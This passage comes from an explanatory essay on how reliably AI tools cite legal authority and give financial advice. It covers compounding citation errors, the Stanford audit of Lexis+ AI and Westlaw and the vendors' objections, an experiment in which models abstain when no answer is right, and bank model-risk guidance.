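Small risks add up over the citations in a brief, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If a brief has 20 citations, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67%. At GPT-5.1's rate of invented citations, only 26% of such briefs would have none. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each citation would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

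Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that knows little about one area of law may invent several cases in the same brief. Suppose 90% of briefs have no errors and the rest have a 20% error rate. The average citation still has a 98% chance of being right, and the expected number of bad citations is still 0.4 per brief, but more briefs are free of errors than if errors were independent. If errors do cluster, a lawyer who finds one invented case should suspect every other citation in the brief.

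The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. If 98% of them were correct, about 20 would be wrong, and a single confidence score for the whole brief would not show which ones. Each citation needs its own check, just as each claim in a chatbot's long reply needs its own confidence estimate.

### Looking up the case

In *Mata*, the lawyers could have exposed all six invented decisions just by searching for each case name in a complete legal database. This check doesn't depend on the model's assessment of itself. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT for the opinions, they got more invented text rather than independent evidence. A confidence score based on repeated answers might have helped, but it would have missed any case that ChatGPT invented consistently, and the lawyers would still have had to choose a threshold.

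A lookup can miss a genuine citation if the database is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues tested automated checkers, searches of CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, found nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it searched elsewhere when the first lookup failed. Commercial databases are more complete, but people who represent themselves, like the tenant, usually have no subscription.

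A lookup also can't catch a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support. Demir reports such citations in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database (42%). *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the right place, date, court and stage of the case. The statute the tenant's assistant named might well exist but set a thirty-day limit for another kind of appeal.

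Software can also look for these subtler errors, but less reliably. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in excerpts from older briefs and added real examples of models misstating what a case decided. GPT-5, working as an agent with legal and web searches, found 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, because free archives often lack the official page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code agent was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Half of the excerpts from briefs had a planted error, so a larger share of flagged passages would be false alarms in ordinary briefs, where most citations are right.

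### The Stanford audit

Commercial legal research tools search a legal database before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes invented cases less likely, and some vendors advertised their tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025), using three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research.

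The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail. Of these, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the place or date, 22 rested on a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. People graded every answer by hand:

- An answer was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.
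- It was incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave a correct answer without citing sources for its main claims.
- It was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it.

The last column leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the error rate among the rest, calculated from the rounded figures.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Error rate without incomplete answers |
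|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong. Magesh and colleagues attribute its low rate of complete answers to its small library, which contains articles about legal practice but not cases and statutes, so the low rate was not a sign of good self-assessment.

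Many of the errors would have passed a check that the source exists. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as though it were in force and linked to a real case, *Byrd v. State*, in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States*. It also described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules about whether certain deadlines are jurisdictional.

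A grader who had not seen the first grades marked 48 of the answers again and gave the same grade 85.4% of the time. Inconsistent grading could therefore explain small differences in the table, but probably not the large gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters complained to the news site Artificial Lawyer that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The company had refused the researchers access to the more suitable Westlaw tool three times. It then let them test the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as the others.

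In a Thomson Reuters statement, Mike Dahn, who manages Westlaw's products, replied that the company had measured about 90% accuracy in its own tests. He suggested that the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data showed a much lower hallucination rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the researchers finished testing its product. It stood by its claim of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", saying "linked" meant that a user could open the source and review it.

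The objection about the mix of questions is reasonable. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult and say their figures don't estimate the error rate on lawyers' everyday questions. But the tools also did badly on general research questions, which are the main reason to buy them. Dahn states that two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, but the statement doesn't include the questions, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure. The LexisNexis defence depends on a narrow meaning of "hallucination", under which the link to *Byrd v. State* would count as a success.

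The two sides also disagree about which errors do harm. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless because a lawyer will notice it on reading the source. Magesh and colleagues think a real but unsuitable source can be more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot. Dahn is right only if lawyers read what they cite, and some do not. Demir describes an October 2026 court order about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

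Dahn adds that even if only 1% of answers were wrong, lawyers would still have to check every answer. On that view, a confidence score could never replace checking, but a lawyer could use it to decide which sources to read most carefully.

### Later tests

These products have changed since 2024, but the best-known later test, *VLAIR* (2025), doesn't show whether they have improved. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing from it. The benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi was accurate on 80% of questions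 and the lawyers on 71%, according to a vendor's press release on Business Wire.

The 80% also cannot be compared with the 65% for Lexis+ AI, because the questions and scoring were different. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds this problem throughout the field. Evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and each evaluation covers particular tools on a particular task at one point in time.

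### When none of the cases is right

A confidence signal is more useful for checking whether a real case supports a claim. Demir tested this with 5,314 items from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. In each excerpt, a court cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five short summaries describes what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 items by replacing the correct summary with a similar one from another case.

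Six ordinary language models still picked one of the summaries in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a summary in 30% of the same items. It also wrongly chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that did have a correct summary, compared with fewer than 8% for the ordinary models.

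Jev was worse than Perplexity's pplx-decider at telling whether any of the summaries was right, so better discrimination does not explain its caution. The probability given to "none of these" had an AUROC of 0.78 for Jev and 0.89 for pplx-decider. Pplx-decider still picked a wrong summary in 56.5% of the items without a right one. Its main problem was that its threshold for choosing "none of these" was too high. A lower threshold would have reduced its wrong picks to about 42%, while raising needless abstentions only from 1.8% to 4.2%.

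Requiring two models to agree also reduced wrong citations. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of held-out items. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but needless human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By Chow's reasoning, this is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. That is almost certainly true of a court filing, because a wrong citation can bring a fine, while a needless review takes a few minutes.

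A law firm that can't send client documents to an outside service may be able to run such a check on its own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 other CaseHOLD items, without showing it the right answers. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and it chose "none of these" about as accurately as Jev did, but it also learned Jev's mistakes.

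In practice, a suitable case may be missing for other reasons, such as a later court having overruled it. Demir's results also come from a benchmark, and Magesh's and Liu's teams counted errors in answers and documents. None of these studies tracked what happened to lawyers or clients afterward, so they provide no evidence that a confidence signal has prevented a fine or a lost case.

### Advice to savers

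Some questions about money, such as how much interest a loan will cost, have answers that anyone can check immediately, so researchers can measure calibration on them in the same way as on court deadlines. Sánchez's audit, described earlier, measured calibration on office work using a folder of finance and insurance documents, and found that answers given with near certainty were often wrong. But it tested whether models could find facts in documents, not whether they could recognise when they have too little information about a saver to advise her.

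A recommendation is much harder to grade by its result. Suppose portfolio A really is better than portfolio B and returns 2 percentage points more per year on average. The difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the years are independent and follow a normal distribution, A still has a 42% chance of doing worse than B in the first year and a 26% chance of being behind after ten years. For the average difference to reach two standard errors, the usual standard for ruling out luck, would take about

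$$\left(\frac{2\times 10}{2}\right)^2 = 100\ \text{years}$$

Having more customers hardly helps, because they all invest in the same markets. If 10,000 people follow the same recommendation for a year, they provide roughly one year of evidence. Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, because there are few separate periods to test them on. A chatbot might say that shares have a 70% chance of beating cash over ten years, but a century contains only ten separate decades. If shares beat cash in seven of them, the true chance could easily be 50%, since a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time.

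Bad advice may also go unnoticed for years. A 30-year-old who follows a chatbot's suggestion to keep her pension in cash may not discover the cost until she is 65. By then the model will be long out of use, and it will be too late to help her by correcting its confidence.

It therefore makes more sense to grade advice on what was knowable when the model gave it. Suppose someone owes $1,000 on a credit card that charges 20% a year, and a chatbot recommends investing her spare $1,000 in a fund with an expected return of 6%. Paying off the debt would certainly save her about $200 a year. The advice is bad even if the fund later rises 30%, and an expert can say so the same day. Experts can test a confidence estimate in the same way if it concerns the facts and reasoning behind the advice instead of the market.

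### How banks check their models

Models that banks use internally often get faster feedback. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 5% chance of default within a year. If defaults are independent, the bank should see about 500, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 45, so 650 defaults would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. In a recession, however, many borrowers default together, so the extra defaults might be due to the recession rather than an error in the model. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

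In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance on such checks in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other banking regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes several checks:

1. Before a model's first use, the bank normally validates it, which includes examining its design, assumptions and data. If an urgent need means using it sooner, the bank should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely.
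2. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.
3. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.
4. Independent experts question the model throughout. They should have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

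Outcomes analysis can include a calibration check like the one for the 10,000 loans. The limits on use and the experts' standing provide what Nelson and Narens call control, because they let someone act on a bad result. The guidance also warns that an accurate model can be risky if people use it for the wrong purpose. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It describes good practice and is not evidence that these checks have reduced losses.

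The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It currently covers, for example, a conventional statistical model that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, but not a chatbot that advises the customer on whether to take it. The Federal Reserve leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. According to *Model Risk Management*, an alert from the consulting firm KPMG, the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

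A bank could still apply outcomes analysis to the chatbot, but it would have to create the data itself. It could record the chatbot's confidence in each answer and have an adviser grade a random sample of answers every month without seeing the confidence scores. Within a few months, the bank would know whether low-confidence answers were wrong more often. To learn whether warning customers about low-confidence answers protects them, it would have to show the warnings to a randomly chosen half of customers and compare what the two groups did with their money.
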